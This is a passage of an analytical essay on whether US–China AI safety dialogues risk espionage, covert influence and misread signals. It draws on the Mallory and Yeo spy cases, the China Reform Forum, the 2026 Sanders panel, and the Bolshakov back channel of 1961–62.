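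On 1 May Mallory began sending documents to Yang over the phone. Yang asked why one page was black at the top and bottom, and Mallory replied that he had crossed out the top-secret marking. He asked for the money in four equal payments on consecutive days, into an account in another name. When Yang pressed him for more documents, Mallory wrote, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid ..." and insisted on being paid first.

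During the same weeks, Mallory was asking former colleagues to put him in touch with CIA security so that he could report the Chinese approach. He may have wanted an innocent explanation on file, since he renewed the request after the search in Chicago. On 24 May he showed the phone to FBI agents. He expected it to have deleted his old messages, but several appeared on the screen.

A jury convicted Mallory on four counts. The trial judge set aside two of them because prosecutors had not shown that those crimes took place in his court's district. He sentenced Mallory to 20 years on the other two, for conspiracy and false statements. The appeal court upheld the result in July 2022.

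The first secret document came only ten weeks after the first video call. Mallory had secrets to sell and needed money, and his request for a sealed phone shows that he was not a naive scholar whom a think tank slowly drew in. The think tank gave two professionals an innocent reason to start talking.

### The academy that Yang named

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences is a real research institution, founded in 1958 and run by the city government, and Chinese policymakers use its publications. Green describes it as a leading think tank. He writes that the FBI has believed since at least 2014 that the MSS's Shanghai bureau has a close relationship with the academy and uses academy employees as spotters and assessors. The FBI also believes that bureau officers have used the academy's name as cover.

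A foreign visitor could fairly easily check for a false name by calling the academy. The call might expose an officer who only claims to work there, but not a real economist who later tells the bureau which visitors seemed short of money. Green gives the FBI's conclusions without the evidence for them, and he leaves open whether Yang ever worked at the academy.

In January 2018, about seven months after Green swore his statement, the Brookings Doha Center, then an overseas branch of the Washington think tank, held a workshop with the academy in Shanghai. Gulf Times reported that the two had signed a memorandum of understanding for joint research and a yearly workshop. The Qatar Tribune's *Brookings Center Shanghai Academy host BRI China MENA relations meet* dates the signing to April 2017, which would put it before Green's statement. The workshop covered the Belt and Road Initiative, China's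 programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and what it meant for the Middle East. Brookings' *Belt and Road Initiative* (2018) lists sessions on trade, banking, industry and energy, with former ministers from Tunisia, Lebanon and Jordan among the speakers. AI came up once, in one scholar's list of fields for cooperation that also included traditional medicine.

A second workshop followed in Doha in December 2019, according to Brookings' *The Belt and Road Initiative* (2019). A Brookings spokesman later said that the collaboration consisted of those two events, that no money changed hands, and that Brookings no longer had ties to the academy. The Washington Free Beacon's *Brookings Institution Partnered With Shanghai Policy Center Under Scrutiny for Spying* reports his statement and calls the academy a "front", a stronger word than any Green used.

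Neither Green nor Brookings reports that anyone approached a participant at either workshop. Brookings' AI dialogue is a separate project with a different partner, Tsinghua University. It is still fair to ask whether the Doha Center knew of the FBI's view when it signed, and the Free Beacon quotes no answer.

### Dickson Yeo

Jun Wei Yeo, known as Dickson Yeo, was recruited in a setting much closer to an expert exchange. In 2015, as a Singaporean doctoral student in public policy, he gave a talk in Beijing on Southeast Asian politics. Afterwards, several people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. Yeo and American prosecutors agreed on this account in the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which accompanied his guilty plea in July 2020.

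Yeo came to understand that at least four of these people were intelligence officers. They used false names but were open about working for the Chinese government. He refused to sign a contract with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, but kept working for the officers. He met one officer about 25 times and another 19 or 20 times, always in China, where border officials regularly took him out of the customs line to keep his identity hidden.

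The officers wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt". They first asked about Southeast Asia, then shifted towards the United States. At a meeting in a hotel room, one of them told Yeo to find out about the US Commerce Department, the trade war and artificial intelligence. More than once, all his contacts gave him exactly the same assignment, so he guessed that a central office in Beijing was sending out the questions.

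In 2018, on an officer's instructions, he set up a fake consultancy under the name of a prominent American firm and advertised jobs. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 résumés, 90% of them from American military or government personnel with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm suggested new contacts almost every day. His handlers advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

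Three Americans wrote reports for Yeo, who told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. A civilian on the Air Force's F-35B programme, who had money troubles, also told him what Japan's purchase of F-35s might mean for the region. An Army officer at the Pentagon, who had confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatized him, wrote about how an American withdrawal would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for that report, through the officer's wife's bank account. A State Department employee wrote about a serving member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000, then worried that he would lose his pension if his employer found out.

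He lived in Washington for about the first half of 2019 and went to events at several think tanks, looking for people who might write papers. That November he flew back to the United States, planning to reveal his real employer to the Army officer and ask for classified material. Law enforcement officers arrested him at the airport before he could do so. The Justice Department announced a sentence of 14 months.

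### Nimbus Hub and other recent approaches

More recent approaches use the same sort of cover. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users drafted emails from a Hong Kong company called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The emails offered paid consultations to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The users wanted each draft to praise the recipient's experience, promise bonuses, stay vague about the work and move the conversation quickly to a video call. One user asked how to install software that swaps faces on live video. Another drafted an email in the name of a Shanghai organization that promotes exchanges with the United States, a cover that dialogue participants might well trust.

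OpenAI compared these emails to a foreign intelligence service's playbook but did not attribute them to Chinese intelligence. It could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no sign that anybody had replied. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, goes further, writing that OpenAI linked the company to operations tied to Chinese intelligence.

The New York Times found a target who did reply, a staff member of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Someone claiming to work for Nimbus Hub offered him $10,000 for insights into American policy, according to FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026). He told his supervisors, and the committee let him keep writing back to learn how the approach worked. FDD's researchers had already traced more than 100 suspicious web domains to a network that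 included Nimbus Hub's site.

An approach may also be aimed at the target's computer. After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation into Chinese repression abroad, someone calling himself Gregory Thompson wrote to its reporters about a consulting job. He later sent them a link to a document and asked for their views on it. The ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* reports that the link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal files. A dialogue participant who gets a draft paper from a new acquaintance has no easy way to rule out a similar attack.

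American counterintelligence officials say AI experts are among the people China tries to recruit. *Safeguarding Academia*, published in August 2025 by the NCSC, the office that leads American counterintelligence, describes a case from a related field. A South Korean consultancy advertised for American semiconductor experts to advise unnamed clients at more than $300 an hour, and turned out to be a front for the Chinese military.

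Recruiters may also offer a scientist an ordinary job. Charles Lieber, a nanoscientist who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with a university in Wuhan worth up to $50,000 a month. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about his involvement in a Chinese talent programme and failing to report the income. Joining such a programme is not in itself illegal. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen. An AI researcher who has never held a clearance is probably more likely to receive a job offer like Lieber's than a phone like Mallory's.

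### How far the cases carry over

Mallory, Yeo and Yeo's three American recruits all supplied information to Chinese intelligence, knowingly or not. Recruiters first reached Yeo after his talk in Beijing and the other four online. None of the five cases began at a standing dialogue. The Justice Department confirms a security clearance for only one of Yeo's recruits, the Air Force civilian. The Army officer presumably had one too, since Yeo's handlers expected classified material from him. Mallory's clearance had ended more than four years before the LinkedIn message.

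None of these court papers, bulletins and company reports describes a case that arose from an AI safety dialogue. Guest and Williams excluded espionage against attendees from their guide to dialogue topics, so the lack of cases in the guide is not evidence either way.

This material doesn't show how often exchanges lead to espionage, because it doesn't record how many conferences and dialogues passed without incident. The largest published number comes from Ken McCallum, then head of Britain's security service MI5, who said in 2023 that suspected Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 Britons online. FDD cites this number as a sign of scale, but it counts approaches, and many of those people may have deleted the message.

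Court cases probably understate the danger to AI researchers. Prosecutors charged Mallory under a law on national defence information, which may not cover a company's unpublished training method, so a researcher who passed one to a friendly professor might never face a similar charge. Some of the cases counted as online could also have followed earlier meetings. A spotter can note a name at a conference, and a stranger can approach that person on LinkedIn months later. Niemeyer does not explain how the recruiter found Mallory. Yeo looked for people to recruit at Washington think tank events, although he reached all three of his known recruits online.

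On the other hand, a service that can collect hundreds of résumés from people with clearances by posting one false job advertisement has little need of a seminar to find them, though it might need one to find AI experts. Many of the people who know how a frontier model works have jobs at private companies and would not answer an advertisement for a defence analyst. A dialogue brings some of them to China more than once and gives them a good reason to stay in touch. But the host of a dialogue is published or at least known, and colleagues may notice if one participant starts writing paid reports for another, whereas Mallory and the people Yeo recruited each dealt with their contacts alone.

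### Collection in the other direction

Chinese participants have reason to worry about the same thing, and some of the evidence is in the Mallory judgment. The paper Mallory sent to Yang summarized a presentation in which he had proposed to his DIA supervisors an operation "to do something unique and sensitive" against China. His handwritten cover page described the subject as science and technology targeting in China. The operation would have involved two covert sources whom Mallory had handled and whom the court calls "the Johnsons". Other documents he scanned explained how American intelligence would gather information from foreign nationals.

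Niemeyer does not reveal whether the DIA approved the operation or what the Johnsons did for a living, so the case does not show that American services use scholars as cover. But the judgment is public, and any Chinese scientist can read in it that an American intelligence officer proposed a covert operation apparently aimed at Chinese science. That scientist may then regard a retired Pentagon official at an expert exchange much as the FBI regards a researcher from the Shanghai academy.

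## Can a dialogue serve a state's influence operation?

A state that uses a dialogue for influence wants participants to adopt a belief, such as that China would slow its AI development if America did, and repeat it to people who trust them back home. Unlike a recruiter, who wants participants' information, the state doesn't need anyone to betray a secret.

People also hold dialogues to persuade each other, so most persuasion at one is harmless. In open persuasion, speakers say who they are and argue for what they want. In guided messaging, they use their real names and jobs but keep to a position that their government has set or approved, and listeners may not know how closely they are keeping to it. In an influence operation, the state hides its role or purpose. An accuser therefore has to show both that a state organized the effort and that it hid its role or purpose, and a message that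 happens to suit Beijing is not proof of either.

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, tries to persuade people openly. His signed article in Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, disputes the idea that America can ignore safety because China does. His affiliate profile at GovAI, *Brian Tse*, lists his positions on a Chinese industry alliance's safety committee and with a national think tank in China, so readers who suspect bias can consider those ties.

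Speakers in a closed meeting are much harder to judge. Suppose three Chinese scholars each say that their government takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. One believes it, one is repeating an approved line that he privately doubts, and one reports to the MSS. The Americans in the meeting can't tell from the statement alone which scholar is which.

A participant who speaks frankly may still be serving the state. MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study of Chinese think tanks by a German research institute, discusses Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel at CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the AI dialogue with Brookings. Zhou has written in foreign newspapers that China restrains Russia from using nuclear weapons, and has presented China as non-aligned, which seems to differ from Beijing's political support for Moscow. He may be bravely speaking his own mind. Beijing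 may tolerate his articles because they encourage Western hopes of a split with Russia, or it may have asked him to write them, since a supporter is more credible if he criticizes a little. MERICS advises looking at the audience, because a message aimed at foreigners is more likely to have been deliberately crafted. That advice is of limited use at a dialogue, where every message is aimed at foreigners.

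### The China Reform Forum

Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that Chinese intelligence used this kind of apparent frankness on a large scale. He made the case in a 2022 book and discussed it in an interview with Kuo, *‘Spies and Lies’*. His main example is the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that presented itself as reform-minded and close to the leadership. Joske concluded that an MSS unit, the Social Investigation Bureau, had run the forum since its founding. That would make it a cover organization, a body that looks independent but gives intelligence officers a false identity or access.

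Undercover officers held posts at the forum as managers and scholars. They told visitors that China would "inevitably" democratize and offered to introduce them to Chinese leaders and other supposed reformers. This access attracted visitors, especially in the early 2000s, and the US embassy quoted many of the officers in dozens of cables. The forum's figurehead was Zheng Bijian, a senior propaganda official who set out the theory of China's "peaceful rise". Joske believes Washington's policy of urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" was partly a response to contacts with the forum. He also says the officers behind the forum ran agents in the United States and tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met.

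The law professor Julian Ku describes an earlier case from Joske's book in his Lawfare review, *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (Ku, 2023). In the 1980s the financier George Soros set up a fund to support Chinese civil society. The fund had to take a local partner, which Joske identifies as a front led by a senior MSS agent, and the partner gained prestige at home and abroad from Soros's name. Joske also found that undercover officers met leading American China scholars through the US-China Policy Foundation, including some who moved in and out of the National Security Council.

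Ku accepts that the MSS penetrated almost every form of high-level contact, but doubts that this changed American policy much. He points out that in the early 2000s China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea and had not begun regular intrusions into waters around islands it disputes with Japan. It also eventually reached a rapprochement with Taiwan's government. American officials were preoccupied with terrorism, Afghanistan and Iraq. The idea of China's "peaceful rise" suited what they already wanted and fitted much of what they could see, so Ku thinks they would probably have believed it without the MSS's help.

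I find Ku's objection convincing on the size of the effect.

Joske identifies the messengers, but his evidence can't show what Washington would have done without them. Even if "peaceful rise" was an honest description of Chinese policy at the time, as some scholars maintain, the deception did harm, because Americans who had known they were talking to intelligence officers would have looked for other evidence. Ku recommends applying an "MSS discount" to what most Chinese contacts say, but he wants the contacts to continue because the United States needs the information.

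### What Chinese think tanks may say

Most Chinese participants in expert exchanges work under political supervision, though they are not undercover officers. MERICS sorts China's more than 1,900 think tanks by their distance from the state. Official ones sit inside party or government bodies. Semi-official ones, such as university centres, have more say over their research, though the parent institution can intervene. Even "civil" think tanks need a sponsoring authority that reviews their seminars and foreign exchanges. The Unirule Institute, a well-known independent centre for market economics, had to close in 2019.

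Since 2013 the Communist Party has also expected think tanks to promote its views abroad. According to MERICS, what they tell foreigners must align with official positions, including in Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings. Scholars seldom have to recite slogans, but those who stray too far from the official line risk their careers or even their safety. At a seminar in October 2023, Chinese think-tank scholars complained about the approvals they need for foreign contact and said the emphasis on official messages made it harder to convince anyone.

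The seminar's host, the Center for China and Globalization, is hard to categorize. It calls itself independent, but until 2021 its founder sat on the council of an association of returned scholars that takes guidance from the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates allies outside the party. MERICS calls the centre's own links to the department "possible". The centre replied that it is a non-governmental, non-party body devoted to better communication between China and the world.

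The Beijing think tank CICIR presents a different problem, because its link to the MSS is publicly known. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, notes that it houses China's main research institute on Xi Jinping's security doctrine, which treats foreign subversion and unrest at home as closely linked threats. CICIR also hosts conferences and Track 2 dialogues with Americans, and its scholars visit Brussels. A European who meets one can apply Ku's discount from the start, which visitors to the China Reform Forum could not do. The affiliation is also a reason to go, since few institutions are better placed to explain how China's security services think about a new technology. But a visitor can't tell whether a particular CICIR scholar is purely a researcher.

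American accounts of such meetings also suggest that Chinese participants' speech is supervised. The Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* draws on interviews in 2018 with 17 analysts at 11 think tanks in Washington and New York. The analysts reported that Chinese institutions needed central government approval to host foreigners, and that the topics and guest list needed approval too. They said conversations had become less candid, and one had given up on Track 2 because he heard little beyond "the Xi Catechism". They also said some Chinese visitors arrived with barely disguised "shopping lists" of questions, especially before a summit. A Chinese scholar told one of the analysts that every meeting with an American expert leads to a written report.

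According to several analysts, Fu Ying, then head of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, organized joint projects mainly with scholars she considered sympathetic to Beijing's view and kept more challenging ones out. At one project meeting she said she hoped some participants would enter government, since otherwise the work would not have been worth much. She later helped lead the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

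Choosing agreeable guests with good prospects is ordinary lobbying, and Fu was open about her hopes, but it can still distort what participants learn. If a host invites only Americans who favour cooperation, each side may leave thinking that the other country is more willing to cooperate than it is. Participants' need for access has a similar effect. One analyst called control of visas China's greatest power, and others admitted softening their tone in public. The interviews come from one side and predate the main AI dialogues, so they are better evidence of the methods available to a Chinese host than of what happens at AI meetings today.

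### The same fear on both sides

The American worry, applied to AI, is most serious in a scenario where nobody lies. Chinese scientists sincerely warn that advanced AI could escape human control. Beijing lets them travel to deliver this warning because it expects the message to have more effect in America than in China, but it keeps that motive hidden. Their American colleagues go home and argue for slower development, or for looser controls on chip exports in exchange for cooperation. American developers then face new laws and public pressure, while Chinese developers make promises that no outsider can verify.

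Some supporters of dialogue share part of this concern. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the party's ambition to build national strength through AI constrains Chinese scientists and companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backed its new AI safety association, CnAISDA, mainly to have a part in global discussions.

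Still, Americans have their own reasons to want a slowdown. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for voluntary slowdowns and that Anthropic has said slowing down would probably be good. Both companies compete with Chinese developers and know firsthand how their systems fail. Ku's objection to Joske applies here too: Americans may have reached an argument by themselves, even if Beijing would like them to accept it.

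Chinese suspicion follows the same logic. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, has cautioned that Washington might use safety talks to hold back China's technology. In this scenario, Western scientists sincerely persuade Chinese colleagues that frontier models are dangerous, the colleagues press for strict rules at home, and American companies keep their lead in chips. Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls with "national security" and fear it will use "AI safety" the same way. Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and in the same remarks objected to stretching the concept of national security too far.

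Western ideas about AI risk do reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential account on the Chinese platform WeChat summarized an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The summary was accurate and favorable, although Amodei is a prominent supporter of chip controls against China. This was open persuasion, since he published the essay under his own name for anyone to read.

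### What outsiders can check

A listener who can't establish a speaker's motives can sometimes check the claim instead. If it holds up, the motive matters much less.

Concordia AI reports that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Anyone can look up the papers, dispute which ones count and try to reproduce the results. Concordia also found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. That figure is awkward for China, which makes Concordia look more credible, but sceptics can also check it against the companies' publications.

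Legal texts are also easy to check, though their enforcement is harder to check. Verifying what a company does with an unreleased model is harder still, and a participant's account of what Chinese leaders privately fear is almost impossible to confirm.

Some acts are informative because an insincere government or company would lose a lot by doing them. It would usually lose little by talking, as a variation on the earlier calculation about red-teaming shows.

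**Illustration (all numbers invented).** An American thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would really restrain its AI developers. If it would, there is a 95% chance that its scholars will say so at a dialogue. If it would not, there is still a 90% chance that they will. Hearing them say it changes the estimate to

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 51%

Now suppose Beijing makes a leading company hold back a finished model after a bad safety test. The chance of that is 20% if Beijing is serious and 4% if it is not:

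0.20 × 0.5 / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5) ≈ 83%

Signing a pledge falls somewhere in between. The Carnegie Endowment suggested watching whether concrete commitments followed the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025. Chinese companies signed an updated set of voluntary safety commitments there, according to Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who helped organize it. But Concordia's figure suggests signing was easier than publishing test results.

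Chinese participants can likewise ask Americans whether a proposed rule would bind American laboratories as tightly as Chinese ones, and whether Washington would let its companies share a safety technique that Chinese developers could use. An American professor's assurance that nobody intends containment is about as easy to give as a Chinese professor's assurance of restraint.

### Accusations in 2026

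The most prominent accusation concerned a public event, a livestreamed panel on the existential threat from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two of the four experts joined by video from China: Xue, and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who respected Sanders's concerns but objected to partnering with "foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

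The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) went much further, calling the panel the culmination of an influence campaign. The institute lobbies for American leadership in computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the matter. It pointed out that Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council and chairs a government expert committee on AI governance, and that both men appear often in Chinese state media. It also claimed Xue used the Senate platform to repeat his view that American chip controls are counterproductive.

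The published remarks do not support that last claim. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* collects the two men's remarks, in which neither mentions chip controls. Xue rejected the idea of a US–China race, proposed "safe zones" for cooperation and wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. He also conceded that Chinese regulation has weaknesses. Zeng said that nobody should build superintelligence without evidence that people can keep it safe, which would also restrict Chinese companies. The Bitcoin Policy Institute also says that Xue's television interview about chip controls took place two months before the panel, but the dates it gives are 14 months apart.

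Xue's remarks fit Beijing's public positions, and his government roles make it plausible that Beijing guided them. But he appeared under his own name and mentioned his work with Zeng on a committee that drew up China's AI governance principles. The institute offers no evidence that Beijing arranged the invitation. Xue's side did get some publicity from the discussion. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute he heads, presented it as a "joint warning".

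Pekingnology also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, commenting on the event, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Chinese officials who suspect that AI safety is a means of containing China could quote him.

Better evidence of covert Chinese influence on American AI policy comes from social media. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs. The first group's users posed as Americans and probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, according to OpenAI's findings as reported in RedState's *Congress Follows the Money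 Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). The first group nearly meets both parts of the definition, because its users hid who they were and probably worked for government clients. OpenAI, which needs data centres itself, found no sign that the posts had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts. The data-centre posts were about household bills, which the users could write about without scientists or a dialogue.

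Republican politicians and industry groups have made broader claims about funding. In September 2026 two House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, for helping to finance opposition to data centres. The People's Forum, one of those non-profits, defended its funding in 2021 by saying that Singham had sold his company and given most of his wealth to political education and similar causes. WXPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, found that technology millionaires who blamed China for local protests offered little direct evidence. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, thought it was bad politics to tell millions of worried Americans that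 Beijing had paid for their opinions.

Some accusers define an influence operation so broadly that they don't need evidence of Chinese direction. Amuse on X's *Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026), a pseudonymous commentary, counts American institutions as part of one if their work reliably helps China, whether or not their members know it or take Chinese money. Under that definition, an American scientist could not clear herself by publishing her accounts and emails, but only by changing her mind about AI risk. *The Stanford Review*'s *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes a separate charge, that a network of American donors, researchers and advocacy groups coordinated a campaign for a slowdown. Coordination among Americans may deserve scrutiny, but it is not evidence of Chinese direction.

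None of these accusations shows that a state has used a closed-door AI dialogue for covert influence. The Sanders panel was public, so anyone can compare the charge against Xue with what he said. If he had spoken at a private meeting, his critics and defenders would have had only the participants' recollections. An American listener would still have had to guess whether "safe zones" was a professor's idea or an offer that the State Council wanted Washington to hear.

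## How do unofficial talks send mixed signals?

Anyone who hears a proposal at a private meeting has to judge whether the speaker's government backs it. A listener who misjudges the speaker's authority may lead their own government to plan around an offer the other government never made, or to ignore a real one. Governments have probably made both mistakes, sometimes with speakers who held official posts.

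### A think tank asks for Mythos

In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials at a closed meeting in Singapore for access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had not released it to the public. Anthropic refused. The meeting was an unofficial Track 2 dialogue hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, but the request still alarmed White House National Security Council officials. US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

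Foreigners who think a Chinese researcher's request comes from Beijing may be right. Chinese participants tend to have closer government ties than American ones, and Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect this to affect how foreigners interpret what they say. But a researcher who is worried about Chinese banks, or wants to impress a director, might make the same request without telling anybody in Beijing.

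A Chinese official could also have mistaken the April refusal for an American government order. Anthropic is a private company, and it had already decided to keep Mythos from the public. The US government did not order it to restrict foreign access until 12 June, about two months later, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the listener's guess about authority.

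The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival government would accept a proposal, and a visiting expert from that country says it would. An authorized speaker would say yes 90% of the time if the government would accept and 10% of the time if it would not. An unauthorized speaker is guessing and would say yes half the time in either case.

Suppose the listener is 80% sure that the expert is authorized:

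P(expert says yes, if the government would accept) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(expert says yes, if it would not) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

P(government would accept, given the yes) = 0.3 × 0.82 / (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18) ≈ 66%

For a listener who is only 10% sure, the first two figures become 0.54 and 0.46, and the estimate rises only to about 33%.

Both listeners heard the same sentence and did the arithmetic correctly, so the error comes from misjudging the speaker's authority. If the expert was guessing, the estimate should have stayed at 30%, and the trusting listener is 36 points too high. If the expert was authorized, it should have risen to 79%, and the sceptical listener has missed most of that increase.

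Guest and colleagues warn that participants who overestimate each other's influence may feel deceived when another participant's institution later does the opposite of what that participant recommended.

### Several dialogues and two tones

Concordia AI counted twelve dialogues between China and the West, which involve very different groups of people. A computer scientist might leave one convinced that China mainly fears losing control of AI, while an economist might leave another convinced that China mainly wants chips. Both may accurately report what they heard.

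In the illustration, suppose a second expert, whom the listener trusts just as much, says that the government would refuse. The listener's estimate falls from 66% back to 30%, where it was before either expert spoke. If the second expert instead agrees with the first, the estimate rises to 90%, but only if the two formed their views separately. If both were repeating what the same well-connected colleague had told them, the second opinion adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 66%, but the listener may never learn that they shared a source.

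Track 1.5 meetings bring together people with different levels of authority. On 25 August 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted about 40 people in Beijing. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) lists central and local officials, scholars and business figures among them. The head of the International Department gave a speech, which visitors could reasonably take as policy. But Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told the newspaper that such dialogues also let participants explore policy options and pass workable proposals to decision-makers. An American participant would have had to distinguish statements of policy from ideas still being explored.

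A government may also hear a softer line in unofficial talks than in official ones. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that at the Geneva talks in May 2024, American envoys complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese side protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Samm Sacks told NPR, in a report carried by KPBS, that she came away from her Track 2 meetings in the summer of 2026 with "a sense of shared vulnerability". An American official who compared the two might conclude that the unofficial tone was the real one and that China's negotiators would soon give way.

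Other explanations for the difference are less hopeful. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing AI risk probably worry about it more than their governments do. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the two delegations in Geneva were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Timing matters too. Jack Shanahan told NPR that he had noticed a change on the Chinese side as the risks became clearer. Even then, NPR found that Washington was preoccupied with cyberattacks and loss of control, and Beijing with regime stability and self-sufficiency in hardware.

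Joint statements by experts cause trouble because readers can mistake them for national positions. Guest and colleagues see a good reason to publish a readout, a short account of the meeting: if each country learns that experts in the other are also worried, it may be less inclined to delay safety measures for fear that its rival will not follow. But this works only if readers treat the experts' views as evidence of what their countries will do, and they can easily read too much into those views. An American may think that a text signed by professors at Chinese state universities has Beijing's approval. A Chinese reader might take Yoshua Bengio's and Geoffrey Hinton's signatures as a sign of American policy, even though both men work in Canada. Officials may also see a joint text as private people making foreign policy, which raises separate legal questions.

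Even a statement by two presidents can commit them to less than it seems to. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each adopted it for its own reasons.

### Bolshakov and the Kennedys

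Between May 1961 and the end of 1962, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, met Georgi Bolshakov at least 35 times. Bolshakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. The American and Soviet leaders both used this back channel, but most of the American government did not know about it. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, learned the extent of the meetings three decades later, according to Slate's *JFK’s Russian Conspiracy* (2017).

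The Kennedys used the channel to take a softer line than they took in public. The United States was officially demanding 20 inspections of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory as part of a nuclear test ban. Robert Kennedy let Moscow know that the president would settle for 10 if the Soviets proposed it. The president had approved this private position, but Khrushchev was suspicious of it and wanted an agreement less than the president did.

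In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev met Bolshakov and gave him an oral message for the president. Bolshakov passed on assurances that Khrushchev would not send offensive weapons to Cuba or cause any disruption before the American elections in November. But Soviet ships were carrying nuclear missiles to the island. The Kennedys concluded that Moscow had used Bolshakov to mislead them, and turned to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, instead. On 5 November the Washington Post ran a column about the deception. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry*, told Moscow that Robert Kennedy was the only person in Washington who knew some of the details, and that he must therefore have approved or ordered the column.

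The Kennedys were right about Bolshakov's authority, since he had come almost directly from Khrushchev, but the authorized message they trusted was false. The Soviets were no more honest through the official channel. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI* records that when Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, visited the White House on 18 October, he defended the arms shipments without mentioning the missiles. Kennedy knew about the missiles by then.

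Five days later, the confusing signal came from the American side this time. The American Interest's *The dangers of back channels* (2017) reconstructs the episode from Soviet reports and White House recordings. Two journalists, Frank Holeman and Charles Bartlett, met Bolshakov separately at Robert Kennedy's request. Each suggested that the United States might remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey if the Soviets took theirs out of Cuba. The president apparently had not approved this. The day before, he had again said that he would negotiate about the Jupiters only after the Soviets had agreed to withdraw their missiles from Cuba. Robert Kennedy may have misunderstood him, or the journalists may have garbled a two-stage proposal.

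Bolshakov told Moscow that the idea of the trade came from Robert Kennedy and his circle. Walter Lippmann suggested the same trade in a newspaper column on 24 October, and Khrushchev publicly demanded it on the 27th, which became one of the most dangerous days of the Cold War. The crisis had seemed close to a settlement until then, so Washington took the demand as a sign that he was hardening his position. According to The American Interest, Bolshakov's report and Lippmann's column probably played a major part in Khrushchev's decision, though nobody can measure how much each contributed.

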